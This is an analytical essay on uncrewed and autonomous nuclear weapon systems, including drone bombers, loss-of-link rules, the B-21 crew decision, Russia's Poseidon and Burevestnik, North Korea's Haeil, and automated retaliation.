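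For a cheap torpedo carrier, Pappas has a reasonable case. For a nuclear patrol, even his figures are hopeless. Keeping one aircraft in the air all year takes 8,760 flight hours, and at the Pacific fleet's rate the Navy would lose:

8,760 ÷ 117 ≈ 75 drones a year

Modern drones are far more reliable than earlier ones, but a country that kept one nuclear-armed aircraft in the air at all times would need a loss rate of one per 876,000 flight hours to lose only one in a century. Crewed bombers would probably miss that target too, which is a reason to avoid airborne alert of any kind.

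### Lowther's drone bomber

Adam Lowther, then a research professor at the US Air Force's research institute, made the fullest public case for a nuclear drone in *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009). He wanted the Air Force to replace its nuclear bombers with a stealthy drone based on the X-47B, an experimental Navy aircraft. The drone would carry two B61 nuclear bombs and cost about $150 million, compared with more than $1 billion for the crewed bomber the Air Force was planning.

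Lowther expected such a drone to be useful in a crisis because it could fly from shorter runways than a B-52, so commanders could spread a fleet over more airfields. Commanders could also recall it at any time before it released a bomb, which they can't do with an ICBM after launch. It could change course to follow a mobile target, or circle if it lost one. It could also fly through air so radioactive that a pilot might not survive.

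A crewed bomber can already do several of these things. Commanders have been able to recall bombers since the 1950s, and a crew can follow a moving target or wait for one. The drone's cost advantage also shrinks when measured per bomb. At $150 million for two bombs, the drone would cost $75 million per bomb. A $1 billion bomber would be cheaper by that measure if it carried 14, and the B-2 can carry 16. The drone's lower price would still let a country buy more aircraft, and an enemy would have to find and destroy each of them. But each extra airfield would need guards, custodians and secure communications for its nuclear weapons.

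A drone can fly through contaminated air without endangering a crew, but this advantage matters only once nuclear explosions have begun. A country that wanted a drone for that purpose could keep it unarmed on the ground in peacetime and avoid most of the dangers of an armed patrol.

Endurance is a stronger argument for using uncrewed aircraft on patrols. Horowitz and colleagues note that uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80 hours, twice as long as the longest B-2 missions, and that a drone refuelled in the air could stay up for several days, until it ran short of engine oil or something broke. The record for a refuelled aircraft is 64 days, set by two men in a Cessna in 1958. Keeping one bomber in the air all year would take about 219 flights of 40 hours, but only 110 of 80 hours, so ground crews would handle live weapons half as often.

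A country that feared a disarming first strike might greatly value uncrewed bombers that can stay in the air for a long time, since an enemy can't destroy an airborne bomber by hitting its base. Horowitz and colleagues think some weaker nuclear states might see drones as a cheap, long-range substitute for bombers, though they add that cheap drones would probably be easier to shoot down. A drone that circled near its targets could strike sooner and might signal resolve more clearly, but it might also convince the other side that an attack was about to begin.

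Lowther anticipated two objections from pilots: that a drone cannot adapt to surprises as a person can, and that having a person aboard increases accountability. He replied that designers set the limits of crewed bombers too, and that people still control a drone from elsewhere. The objection about adaptability has weakened since then. Shield AI, an American company, has put its piloting software on a range of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*. The objection about accountability is harder to dismiss, although a remote operator who had to press the button would bear much the same responsibility as a pilot. *Out of the Loop Again* quotes Lowther's later call for an automated response system, which would remove people from parts of the response as well as from the cockpit.

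### Nobody beside the weapon

Alexander Velez-Green argued in CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) that militaries should automate many things but not nuclear bombers. In 2019, he, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that flying a nuclear bomber without a crew weakens surety because nobody has physical control of the weapons. Leaders who sent such an aircraft on patrol would in effect be delegating the decision to start a nuclear war to its communications links and onboard automation.

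That last claim seems too strong for a drone whose bombs stay locked until an authentic code arrives. If the lock works, a faulty autopilot can lose a bomb or deliver it to the wrong country, but can't make it explode. Leaders would have given the machine custody of the bombs but kept the decision to strike. The claim is fair for a drone that carries everything it needs to arm its own weapons.

Losing custody of a nuclear-armed drone would be serious in itself. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, a stealthy surveillance drone that had come down on its territory. Horowitz and colleagues say that it crashed. Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* says Iran probably captured it by jamming its communications and feeding it false coordinates. Capture would be more worrying, but even a malfunction would have put a nuclear weapon in Iranian hands if the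 drone had carried one. A senior American defence official told the magazine that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to.

Crewed aircraft can also crash in the wrong country, but a crew can notice when the instruments disagree with the view from the window and try to reach a friendly airfield or ditch in deep water. It can also disconnect a suspect computer from the controls. Horowitz and colleagues worry that without anyone aboard to do that, a hacker might take over the aircraft. In their worst case, which they consider less likely, a third party would hijack one country's nuclear drone and use it to attack another, and the victim would retaliate against the drone's owner. Cutting the drone's outside communication links would block some ways of hacking it but not all, and its owner could then no longer recall it.

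A drone also removes some dangers, because it has no frightened captain like Savitsky and no aircrew who might start a strike on their own. No one can be alone with the weapon in flight, so the two-person rule would apply to the operators on the ground, who could check each other about as well as two officers in a launch control centre do. They would still depend on data from the drone to know where it was and what it was doing, and the controllers of DASH learned that such data can be unreliable.

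### When the link fails

Every remotely controlled aircraft needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its operators. It can return to base, wait for contact to resume, or continue its mission. Almost any of these is acceptable for a surveillance drone. The choice is more serious for a nuclear-armed drone, which would follow the same rule whether a cable had broken or an enemy had destroyed its headquarters, because it can't distinguish between the two.

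An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the rule. A country keeps ten drones in the air all year on 80-hour patrols, or 1,095 patrols a year. A harmless fault cuts the link on one patrol in 1,000, and nine in ten of those faults clear within a day. In a war, the enemy jams nine of the ten drones before any order goes out, and half of the jammed links recover within a day. Leaders may intend to keep the war non-nuclear, so the last column covers the case in which they have ordered no nuclear strike.

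| Rule when contact fails | Mistaken strikes from harmless faults | Drones that strike if leaders order it | Drones that strike if the enemy jams them and leaders order nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at once | None | 1 of 10 | None |
| Wait a day, then return | None | 5 or 6 of 10 | None |
| Wait a day, then go on | About one every nine years | 10 of 10 | 4 or 5 of 10 |
| Go on at once | About one a year | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

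Returning to base is the safe rule for a drone that loses contact. Horowitz and colleagues mention it as an obvious precaution, and the US bombers' turn-back rule of 1958 was the same. But it lets an enemy send most of the patrol home by jamming its communications. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes jamming technology as cheap and technologically simple. An enemy planning a first strike could jam the drones and then attack their bases as they landed. If a government had bought the drones because it feared such a strike, they would be least dependable when it needed them.

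An armed drone that loses its communications link can circle while it waits for the link to recover, and long endurance lets it wait longer. But its fuel and oil will eventually run out, so it will still have to return to base or continue its mission. An enemy who can jam the link for longer than the drone can fly can still force that choice. While the drone circles out of contact, neither side can be sure what it will do next.

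If a drone carries on with its strike after losing its radio link, jamming the link cannot stop it. The only deterrent value of this rule is that an enemy who knew about it would have a strong reason to leave the links alone. That works only if the enemy believes the rule is real and can avoid triggering it by accident. Armies and navies routinely jam each other in conventional war, and they may not know which signals control a nuclear drone. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight could also cause a strike by interfering with a radio link, which is much easier than stealing a warhead. A government is very unlikely to choose this rule in peacetime, but it might be tempted to switch to it in a crisis, when false alarms and jamming are both more likely.

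Extra links would help. If each drone had three independent links, and the enemy could jam each link nine times in ten, about 27 per cent of the drones would stay in contact, compared with 10 per cent if each had only one. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-endurance drones without weapons could relay messages if satellites failed, which seems a better use for them than carrying bombs. But no number of links guarantees contact, and links that share a satellite or a control station can fail together.

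Modern US warheads need a signal of human intent, which a drone would have to receive over its communications link. This requirement is already a reason for the drone to return if it loses the link. If engineers stored the signal in the aircraft so that the drone could continue alone, the signal would no longer represent anyone's intent at the time of the strike.

A crew can also find out more before deciding, by trying other radios, listening to public broadcasts, or looking for explosions on the horizon. A British submarine captain does this by running a long series of checks before opening the prime minister's letter. This approach depends on the judgment of a few isolated people, and B-59 showed how dangerous that can be. A designer could program a drone to run similar checks, but would have to decide in advance which signs of war were enough.

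A submarine is nearly always silent and often hard to reach, so an uncrewed one that went home whenever it lost contact would hardly patrol at all. It would have to wait, perhaps for months, and fire only on a valid code, much as American crews do now. Its rule for starting a strike could therefore be as strict as a crewed submarine's. Custody would be the harder problem, since nobody would be aboard to repair the submarine, notice a leak or stop someone from towing it away.

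Hruby and Miller describe a proposal by Jessica Cox and Heather Williams to ban or limit fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. The proposal would cover a drone that kept going after losing contact, at least from the moment the link failed. Hruby and Miller prefer a ban on all fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until engineers understand them better.

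### The B-21 and its two pilots

The B-21 Raider, the US Air Force's new stealth bomber, is the aircraft most likely to require a practical decision on these arguments. It will carry nuclear weapons, and the original requirement was for a bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations", according to a heavily redacted 2015 Pentagon audit obtained by TWZ, a defence news site, in 2017. Just before the bomber's public unveiling in 2022, someone with direct knowledge of the programme told reporters that adding a pilotless mode was still an option.

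Air Force leaders have never shown much enthusiasm for using that option with nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, then head of Global Strike Command, which runs the service's bombers and ICBMs, told reporters he had seen no good argument that an uncrewed bomber would have a "significant advantage". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he also doubted AI could reliably bring home a half-billion-dollar aircraft and provide the necessary surety. Horowitz and colleagues cite an Air Force plan for drones in which the service warned that nuclear strike might not be feasible for them without new safeguards, and that it might not consider the mission even then. General Robin Rand, who led the command in 2016, said he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for the nuclear mission. In 2021, Hruby and Miller wrote that the plan was to use autonomy only for non-nuclear missions.

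The recent argument over the B-21 bomber's crew was about who should sit in the second seat. In a memo dated 15 August 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, proposed a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who runs the sensors and weapons. He argued that the bomber would need a wide mix of skills, from electronic warfare to replanning a mission in combat. TWZ took the proposal as a strong hint that the B-21 could already do much of its own flying, since a single pilot would need help on a very long mission. TWZ still called fully uncrewed flights "very aspirational".

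The Air Force decided on 9 July 2026 that the B-21 will fly with two pilots, like the B-2, rather than one. Some weapon systems officers will retrain as pilots for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* states that two pilots best suit the bomber's missions and that the service wants to keep the officers' combat experience. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) cites Bussiere's successor, General Stephen Davis, who said the B-2 ended up with two pilots partly because each aircraft cost so much and there were so few of them.

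The decision is weak evidence of a commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. Both proposals put two people in the cockpit, so either crew could have satisfied the two-person rule. The announcement does not mention nuclear weapons or uncrewed flight, and its reasons would apply equally to a bomber that carried only conventional bombs. The decision does show that the Air Force expects to have people aboard when the first B-21s reach their base in South Dakota, which it plans for 2027. It doesn't show whether the aircraft could fly without them, or rule out a later change. The generals' earlier statements are better evidence about nuclear missions, but they express preferences that a successor could reverse.

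A policy of crewing only nuclear missions also depends on knowing which missions are nuclear. TWZ suggests that uncrewed B-21s might one day make routine flights between bases. In 2007, a routine flight from Minot to Barksdale that was supposed to carry unarmed missiles carried nuclear-armed ones because of a mistake on the ground. If ground crews made the same mistake with an uncrewed bomber, the United States would unintentionally put a nuclear-armed drone in the air.

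### Pilotless bombers elsewhere

Russian officers have talked more openly about a pilotless nuclear bomber. In 2012 Lieutenant General Anatoly Zhikharev, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, said that the country was considering one as a sixth-generation aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues cite a report that it might enter service in the 2040s. CNAS reported that in July 2016 unnamed officials told Pravda about a hypersonic bomber that would strike from outer space and have an uncrewed version, but noted that nobody had confirmed this. These statements describe distant ambitions and are not evidence that such an aircraft exists, but they suggest that at least some Russian commanders do not share Rand's attachment to the man in the loop.

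China has the technology to go further but has not stated its intentions. Hruby and Miller list the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, and the HSU-001, a very large uncrewed submarine, among Chinese systems that may use AI to operate more autonomously. Neither is known to carry nuclear weapons, but Hruby and Miller include them because China publishes so little about its nuclear forces that outsiders have to look for clues in its other weapons. For North Korea, Horowitz and colleagues mention a report that it might use drones to scatter radioactive material over South Korea, which would not involve a nuclear explosion.

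Russia has also reportedly developed a launcher that sits on the seabed and holds Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo. The launcher would have no crew, but it would be more like a silo than a drone bomber, because it would stay in place and its weapon would leave only once.

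## Delivery vehicles that find their own way

Like a drone bomber, Poseidon has no crew, steers itself and could travel for days. But nobody expects it to return, so it is a delivery vehicle and not a platform. Nuclear-armed ballistic missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s, but people decide almost everything about the strike before launch. Some newer vehicles leave more to be decided after launch. The table orders delivery vehicles by how much is undecided at launch.

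| Still open at launch | Nuclear-armed example | In service today? |
|---|---|---|
| Small steering corrections on a planned path | Minuteman III and other ballistic missiles | Yes |
| The vehicle's exact position, which it checks against the ground below | American air-launched cruise missile | Yes |
| How to get past defences | Hypersonic glide vehicles; possibly Poseidon | Yes for manoeuvring; no confirmed case of a vehicle reacting to a pursuer |
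| Whether and when to attack | Poseidon, according to one Russian expert | Not confirmed |
| Which target to attack | None; Bomarc, an American interceptor, came closest | No confirmed case |

### Fixed paths, maps and evasion

A ballistic missile's computer has the least to work out in flight, because it does most of the steering in the few minutes while the engines burn. Some missiles also use star sightings to correct their inertial instruments, a method Horowitz and colleagues call astro-inertial navigation.

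A cruise missile flies under power, often for hours, so small navigation errors have time to grow. If its inertial system drifted by one kilometre an hour (an invented figure), the missile would be five kilometres off course after five hours and might fail to destroy a bunker even with a nuclear warhead. The American air-launched cruise missile, in service since the early 1980s, corrects this drift by terrain matching. Its radar altimeter measures the height of the ground at a series of points, and a computer finds the closest match on a stored map to work out the missile's position and steer it back to its route. The missile also flies low to stay beneath enemy radar. Human planners still choose the target and the route.

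A missile can evade defenses by weaving or changing height at points that planners fixed in advance, without detecting anything, or by detecting a defender and changing course in response. The machine chooses the route only in the second case, and it might then take a live warhead somewhere no planner had considered, such as through a neutral country's waters.

Public sources rarely make clear which of the two a weapon does. In a survey of weapons that may use AI, Saalman lists China's hypersonic glide vehicles and DF-26 ballistic missile under precision guidance and manoeuvring. A glide vehicle separates from its rocket, then turns and glides through the upper atmosphere. Saalman also lists the CJ-10, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, under autonomy and swarming. These listings do not establish that a Chinese nuclear weapon can choose a new route in response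 to a threat.

### Bomarc and SAGE

Bomarc, an uncrewed interceptor that the US Air Force deployed from 1959 to 1972, left more to machines than most later nuclear weapons do. It was built to destroy Soviet bombers and flew at more than twice the speed of sound. It could carry a nuclear warhead of roughly ten kilotons, so it did not need a direct hit. But because bombers move, nobody could give the missile a fixed aim point before launch.

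A computer network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) solved this problem from the ground. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to direction centres, where very large computers combined it into tracks of individual aircraft. Officers judged which tracks were hostile and assigned weapons to them. After a Bomarc took off, the computer kept recalculating where the missile would meet the bomber and radioed course corrections. For roughly the last ten miles, the missile used its own radar to home in on an aircraft.

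People chose the bomber, a computer on the ground kept updating the missile's destination, and a radar on board selected which echo to follow. If two aircraft were flying close together, the radar could presumably have locked on to either. This was very limited target selection, within a small patch of sky that officers had picked minutes earlier. The US Air Force could tolerate it because a mistake would probably have meant hitting the wrong bomber rather than the wrong city, although a nuclear explosion near an airliner or above a Canadian town would have been a disaster.

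Bomarc is also a reason to count machines on the ground when placing a weapon in the table. The missile itself was fairly simple, and most of the automation was in SAGE's concrete buildings, some of them hundreds of miles away. Analysts think Russia still keeps nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. These also rely on guidance from ground radar and computers.

### What Russia has shown of Poseidon

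In March 2018, President Vladimir Putin confirmed the existence of Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle earlier known as Status-6. He said it would carry "massive nuclear ordnance" against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets. Horowitz and colleagues expect it to add only marginally to Russia's deterrent because it could not reach command centres, missile silos or cities far inland.

Most of the published figures are claims or estimates, and nobody has published measurements of the vehicle's length, range, maximum depth or speed. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a reported length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Estimates of top speed vary more. Horowitz and colleagues use 70 knots (130 kilometres an hour), while the Argentine newspaper El Cronista attributes a figure of up to 100 knots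 to Russian defence ministry documents and specialist analyses.

Russia's most specific claim is about propulsion. Putin said that in a test in late October 2025, a submarine launched Poseidon with a booster engine, and the vehicle then started its nuclear reactor and ran on it for "a certain period of time". If this is true, Russian engineers have gotten the hardest part of the design to work at least once. But Putin did not give the length of the run, the speed or the depth, so the test does not support the claims about range and speed.

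The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon "nuclear super torpedo" goes to sea* says nobody has confirmed that Poseidon exists as a weapon ready for deployment. It adds that Russia cannot test the complete system without risking an environmental catastrophe, which is a little unfair because militaries routinely test nuclear missiles with dummy warheads. Russia could send a Poseidon across an ocean with a dummy warhead too, though it would risk losing a reactor at sea. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

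The submarines are easier to verify because people can photograph them. According to The Insider, Russia's only current carrier is the *Belgorod*, which the navy converted from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine and fitted with four launch tubes for Poseidon. Nilsen reports that the *Belgorod* and surface ships have taken Poseidon into Arctic waters for tests. The *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine built to carry the weapon, reportedly has room for six. Shipbuilders began work on it in 2014 and were supposed to deliver it in 2020, but they didn't launch it until November 2025. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea. Military bloggers were the first to report the voyage, and neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had announced it when Nilsen wrote about it the next day.

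Official statements have made Poseidon sound slightly closer to deployment than it is. In May 2026 Putin said that work on it was "in the final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. On 26 July he said that Russia was moving towards completing the vehicle and putting it on combat duty, as reported in RIA Novosti's *Putin Spoke about Putting the Poseidon Vehicle on Combat Duty* (2026). On the same day the navy's commander, Admiral Alexander Moiseev, said that the fleet already had a Poseidon carrier. TV Centre's *Navy Chief Moiseev* identified it as the *Khabarovsk*, which had not yet been to sea. At the end of October, Sputnik's *Poseidon Carrier Khabarovsk Is about to Join the Navy* (2026) still described its entry into service as imminent.

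Russian specialists interviewed by the newspaper Izvestia expect a longer wait. They thought the navy might receive the *Khabarovsk* within a year or two and that the first Poseidons would go on duty before 2030, according to Phoenix New Media's *Russia's Poseidon Nuclear-Powered Underwater Drone Moves Ahead in Testing* (2026). The *Khabarovsk* will join the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a facility for the weapon. Work on a second submarine of the same type, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025.

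### Does it use AI to evade its hunters?

The idea that Poseidon uses AI comes mainly from a December 2016 article on Free Press, a Russian news site. The article suggested that the weapon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on the way to its target. Horowitz and colleagues call this ability "notional" and cite the naval analyst H.I. Sutton, who disputes it. Sutton expects Poseidon's route planning to be simple, because simple systems are reliable, and its course to be fairly direct. He also doubts that it is particularly quiet.

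Press reports have repeated the claim without adding evidence. VietNamNet's *Russia Is about to Activate the "Doomsday Weapon" Poseidon*, from July 2026, states that AI and GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, guide the weapon together, but gives no source. GLONASS cannot guide it for most of a deep voyage, because satellite signals do not reach hundreds of metres under water. Poseidon would have to navigate mainly by inertial instruments, perhaps with help from sonar or a map of the seabed.

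Sutton's view seems more likely. A vehicle has to detect a pursuer before it can evade it, and under water that means listening. At 70 knots, the rush of water past the hull would drown out most other sounds. A slower Poseidon could hear better, but it would lose much of the speed that is supposed to protect it. A few planned turns would be easier to build and test, and Russian officials could still describe them as evasion. Unless better evidence appears, Poseidon belongs with the vehicles that follow a planned route.

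There is no public evidence that Poseidon can choose its own targets. Horowitz and colleagues found none in 2019, and Putin and his admirals did not describe such an ability in their 2025 and 2026 statements.

For a port, Poseidon would not need one, because a port stays where it is. The claim about aircraft carriers is harder to explain. At 70 knots, Poseidon would take nearly 11 hours to cover 750 nautical miles. A group of ships moving at 25 knots could by then be anywhere within about 270 nautical miles of where it started:

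(750 ÷ 70) × 25 ≈ 268

Even a very large explosion would not cover an area of that size. Russia would have to send Poseidon the ships' new positions on the way, launch it from much closer, or let it search for the ships itself. Horowitz and colleagues think the Kremlin might see more use for Poseidon in a limited nuclear strike at sea than on land. Russia might therefore want the weapon to find its own target in this role.

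Some non-nuclear weapons already find their own way to targets. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late Cold War, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars it detects. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (November 2026) reported that Russia was using civilian AI computing modules in several kinds of strike weapon with machine vision. So Russian engineers have at least some of the technology.

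The consequences of an error would be far greater with a nuclear warhead. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a vehicle that selected the wrong target could escalate a war its owner meant to limit, or hit a country that was not in the war. The weapon would destroy something nobody had chosen, even though someone had deliberately started the strike and the two-person rule and the coded locks had worked as intended.

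### Two days under way

Poseidon is very fast for an underwater vehicle but very slow for a nuclear weapon. Horowitz and colleagues calculated how long it would take to reach New York at 70 knots. Dividing the same distances by the claimed speed of 100 knots gives the times in the last column.

| Launched from | Distance (nautical miles) | At 70 knots | At 100 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Island, at the edge of the Barents Sea | 4,000 | 57 hours | 40 hours |
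| Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland | 2,900 | 41 hours | 29 hours |
| Near Bermuda | 750 | 11 hours | 7.5 hours |

A missile from Russia would cover a similar distance in about half an hour. Even at the highest speed claimed for it, Poseidon would need more than a day from either of the northern starting points.

Those hours could make a war harder to end. Suppose Russia launches a Poseidon from the Denmark Strait and the two governments agree to a ceasefire ten hours later. At 70 knots, the weapon still has more than 30 hours to travel. If nobody can recall it, it will destroy an American port more than a day after the ceasefire, and the American president will have to decide whether the ceasefire still holds. Ballistic missiles do not cause this problem, because they land before anyone has time to negotiate.

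Russia could warn the United States and disclose the route, so that the US Navy could try to intercept the weapon and the authorities could evacuate the port. That would require considerable trust between governments that had just been at war. Fear of an undisclosed launch alone might prevent a ceasefire, since the United States could not easily verify a Russian assurance that no Poseidons were on their way. Launching from near Bermuda would shorten the wait but, as Horowitz and colleagues note, also bring the submarine closer to American coastal defences.

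### Calling a weapon back

The obvious remedy is a link through which Russia could order a Poseidon to stop, but it is not publicly known whether Poseidon has one. Such a link would be difficult to build because seawater absorbs radio waves. Only very low frequencies penetrate far enough to be useful, and they carry little information and fall well short of 1,000 metres. Poseidon might have to rise towards the surface at set times to receive a signal, which would slow it down and make it easier to find.

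A recall link would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a submarine has fired all six of its Poseidons and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the recall (an invented figure), independently of the others. The chance that all six receive it is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The chance that at least one of the six kept going would be about one in four. If the failures had a shared cause, such as a destroyed transmitter, all six might keep going.

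The link would also create a weakness, because a vehicle that accepts messages can accept a wrong one. Horowitz and colleagues expect such a vehicle to face many of the same risks as a nuclear drone, including malfunctions and hijacking by a third party. Authentication codes reduce the danger, as they do for launch orders. Engineers could reduce it further by letting the vehicle accept only an order to stop. A false message could then cancel a strike but not start or redirect one, so the link would threaten only the "always" half of positive control.

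Russia may be unwilling to accept even that, although it is the country that would benefit most from a recall link at the end of a war. Nilsen describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of a nuclear war. A government that buys a weapon for that purpose wants to be sure it will arrive, and an enemy who learned to imitate the stop order could disarm it. The case against a turn-back rule like the one for American bombers in 1958 is even stronger, because the headquarters that would have to send the order to proceed might no longer exist.

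### Burevestnik and Haeil

Russia and North Korea are each working on another nuclear delivery vehicle with a long journey time. Russia's Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor, and North Korea's Haeil ("tsunami") is an underwater drone. The table gives the longest run each government has claimed.

| Vehicle | Longest claimed run | Average speed | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
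| Poseidon | Not stated | Not stated | Carrier submarine on sea trials since August 2026 |
| Burevestnik | 14,000 km in about 15 hours (October 2025) | About 930 km/h | Russia apparently preparing another test in August 2026 |
| Haeil-2 | 1,000 km in 71 hours (April 2023) | About 14 km/h | Tests in 2023 and 2024; no sign that it is ready for use |

The Burevestnik test is better supported. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, reported the 15-hour flight to Putin, and Focus.ua's *Russia Prepares New Tests of the Nuclear "Burevestnik"* says that Norwegian military intelligence later confirmed it. Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of 'Burevestnik' cruise missile* cites American intelligence and Western analysts who counted at least 13 tests by 2019, only two of them partial successes. It also links the missile to an explosion in August 2019 that killed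 five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company, and fatally injured two other people.

Putin has since announced that the trials are complete. Yet in August 2026 analysts saw both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight, at an airfield on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). A country may test a missile it has finished developing, but after so many failures this programme probably still has problems to solve.

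Gerasimov said the missile carried out all the required vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, which he presented as proof that it could evade air and missile defences. Those manoeuvres fit a planned course at least as well as one that responds to threats. Burevestnik would be easier to recall than Poseidon, because it flies through the air and could in principle receive ordinary radio or satellite signals throughout its flight. It is not publicly known whether Russia has given it a receiver for them. Its range might also let it circle for hours before attacking. But specialists think air passes directly through the reactor to cool it, so the missile may leave a radioactive trail. Peacetime patrols would then contaminate the area below and perhaps help others to track the missile.

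Haeil is much slower. In its first reported test, in March 2023, it spent more than 59 hours under water before its operators detonated it off North Korea's east coast. The state news agency KCNA said North Korea could deploy it from any coast or port or tow it behind a ship, according to TRT World's *North Korea tests new underwater 'nuclear attack drone'*. At the speed of the Haeil-2 test a month later, a 500-kilometre trip would take about a day and a half, nearly as long as Poseidon's journey from the Denmark Strait to New York. Even a weapon without intercontinental range could therefore still be on its way when the two sides try to end a war.

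Both governments, or their supporters, have threatened to flood coasts with a radioactive tsunami. The Insider reports modelling that shows an underwater nuclear explosion could not produce a catastrophic tsunami, although a nuclear explosion in a harbour would still be terrible. TV Azteca's *North Korea Tests a Nuclear Underwater Drone* cites analysts who doubted in 2023 that Haeil was ready to deploy. By October 2026, when Jeong reviewed the programme in *North Korea's underwater threat demands vigilance*, North Korea had moved on to testing a fast new torpedo, Zam-2.0, whose performance nobody outside the country had verified. Jeong warns against dismissing such weapons as bluff, which is reasonable advice about North Korea's intentions. But a drone that takes three days to travel 1,000 kilometres needs to navigate well, and Haeil's guidance remains almost entirely unknown.

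### If a weapon can wait, when does the strike begin?

Launching a ballistic missile counts as strike initiation because the missile will then reach its target unless something stops it. The same may not be true of Poseidon. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, told Izvestia that it could stay motionless somewhere in the ocean and set off as soon as it received a signal. A nuclear reactor would make a long wait more practical than batteries would. No Russian official seems to have confirmed this ability, and no known test has demonstrated it. Ordinary loitering weapons wait for much shorter periods. UA.News' *The Russians have begun using a new Kub-10ME kamikaze drone* describes a Russian attack drone that, according to its manufacturer, can circle over a target area for a time before it attacks.

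Whether launch is still the decisive act depends on what the weapon does if it never receives another message. If it continues to the target, launch starts the strike, even if the weapon has a recall link, because a recall is only one of the things that might stop it. If it waits for an authentic order, launch only puts it into position, and the order to attack starts the strike. The definition works in both cases, but in the second the decisive act may come weeks after the weapon leaves its submarine.

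A waiting Poseidon would be much more like an uncrewed platform than a missile. It would carry a live warhead, with nobody beside it, before anyone had decided to use it. It might be worse than a drone bomber in one respect, because it is not designed to return. If the crisis ended peacefully, Russia would have to send a ship to recover the warhead and reactor from the ocean, or leave them there.

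William Alberque, a former NATO official, has suggested that Russia could launch Poseidons early in a crisis, announce that they were in the water, and threaten to strike American submarine bases if the United States intervened. Newsit.gr's *Putin Sent the Nuclear Submarine Khabarovsk to Sea* reported his remarks in August 2026. This threat makes sense only if Russia can still hold the weapons back. If they were already on their way and nobody could stop them, the United States would gain nothing by staying out.

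Horowitz and colleagues note that when a vehicle can loiter before receiving authority to strike, its launch does not necessarily mean that an attack is imminent. But the United States would have no way to tell whether a Poseidon was still waiting for orders or had already received them. It would look the same on sonar either way, if sonar operators could find it at all. An American president might have a day or two to respond, far longer than the ten minutes a missile attack allows, and still not know whether the strike had begun.

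## Automatic retaliation and automated threats

Horowitz and colleagues' central hypothesis is that the less a state trusts its second strike, the more risk it will accept from automation. A government that is sure it could retaliate gains little from a faster response. It can also risk doubting a warning, because it could still retaliate if the attack turned out to be real. But a state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first hour has more reason to automate its warning system, its patrols, its choice of targets or the launch itself.

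What automation could do for such a government depends on which part of its second strike is weak. Roughly:

chance of retaliating = chance that enough weapons survive × chance that a valid order reaches them

An automatic system that waits for an attack to land can improve only the chance that an order gets through. The figures below are invented.

| State | Weapons survive | Order gets through | Chance of retaliating | With automatic orders |
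|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 95% | 95% | 90% | 94% (orders 99% reliable) |
| Vulnerable leaders and communications | 90% | 30% | 27% | 81% (orders 90% reliable) |
| Vulnerable weapons | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% (orders 99% reliable) |

The state with vulnerable weapons has the worst second strike, but it gains almost nothing from automatic retaliation because automatic orders cannot launch missiles that the enemy has already destroyed. Automation would help it only by launching before the enemy's warheads arrived, based on warnings that have so far always been false. So the hypothesis seems right about the willingness to take risks, but the most dangerous kind of automation should be more tempting to states that fear for their weapons than to states that fear for their leaders.

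The Soviet Union is the only state known to have come close to automatic retaliation, and it worried mostly about losing its leaders and communications. Podvig writes that in the 1970s it was fairly confident that many of its silo missiles would survive an attack, provided that launch orders could reach them. However, one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

Short warning time is a separate motive for automating retaliation. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described the timetable in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed, the leaders might take more than 10 minutes to decide, and the order would then reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Soviet engineers had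 already automated nearly everything except the decision, so saving more time would have meant giving the leaders less time to decide.

Soviet leaders also feared that an attack would kill them before they could decide anything. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet arsenal, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined Korobushin's interview, said the Pershings could only have been meant for the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

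Distrust of a state's own officers is another motive for automating retaliation, and it helped to produce the Soviet system for remote launch. The obvious safeguard for an automatic system is to leave a few officers in charge of the last step, but a ruler who worries about disloyalty would want nobody in that role.

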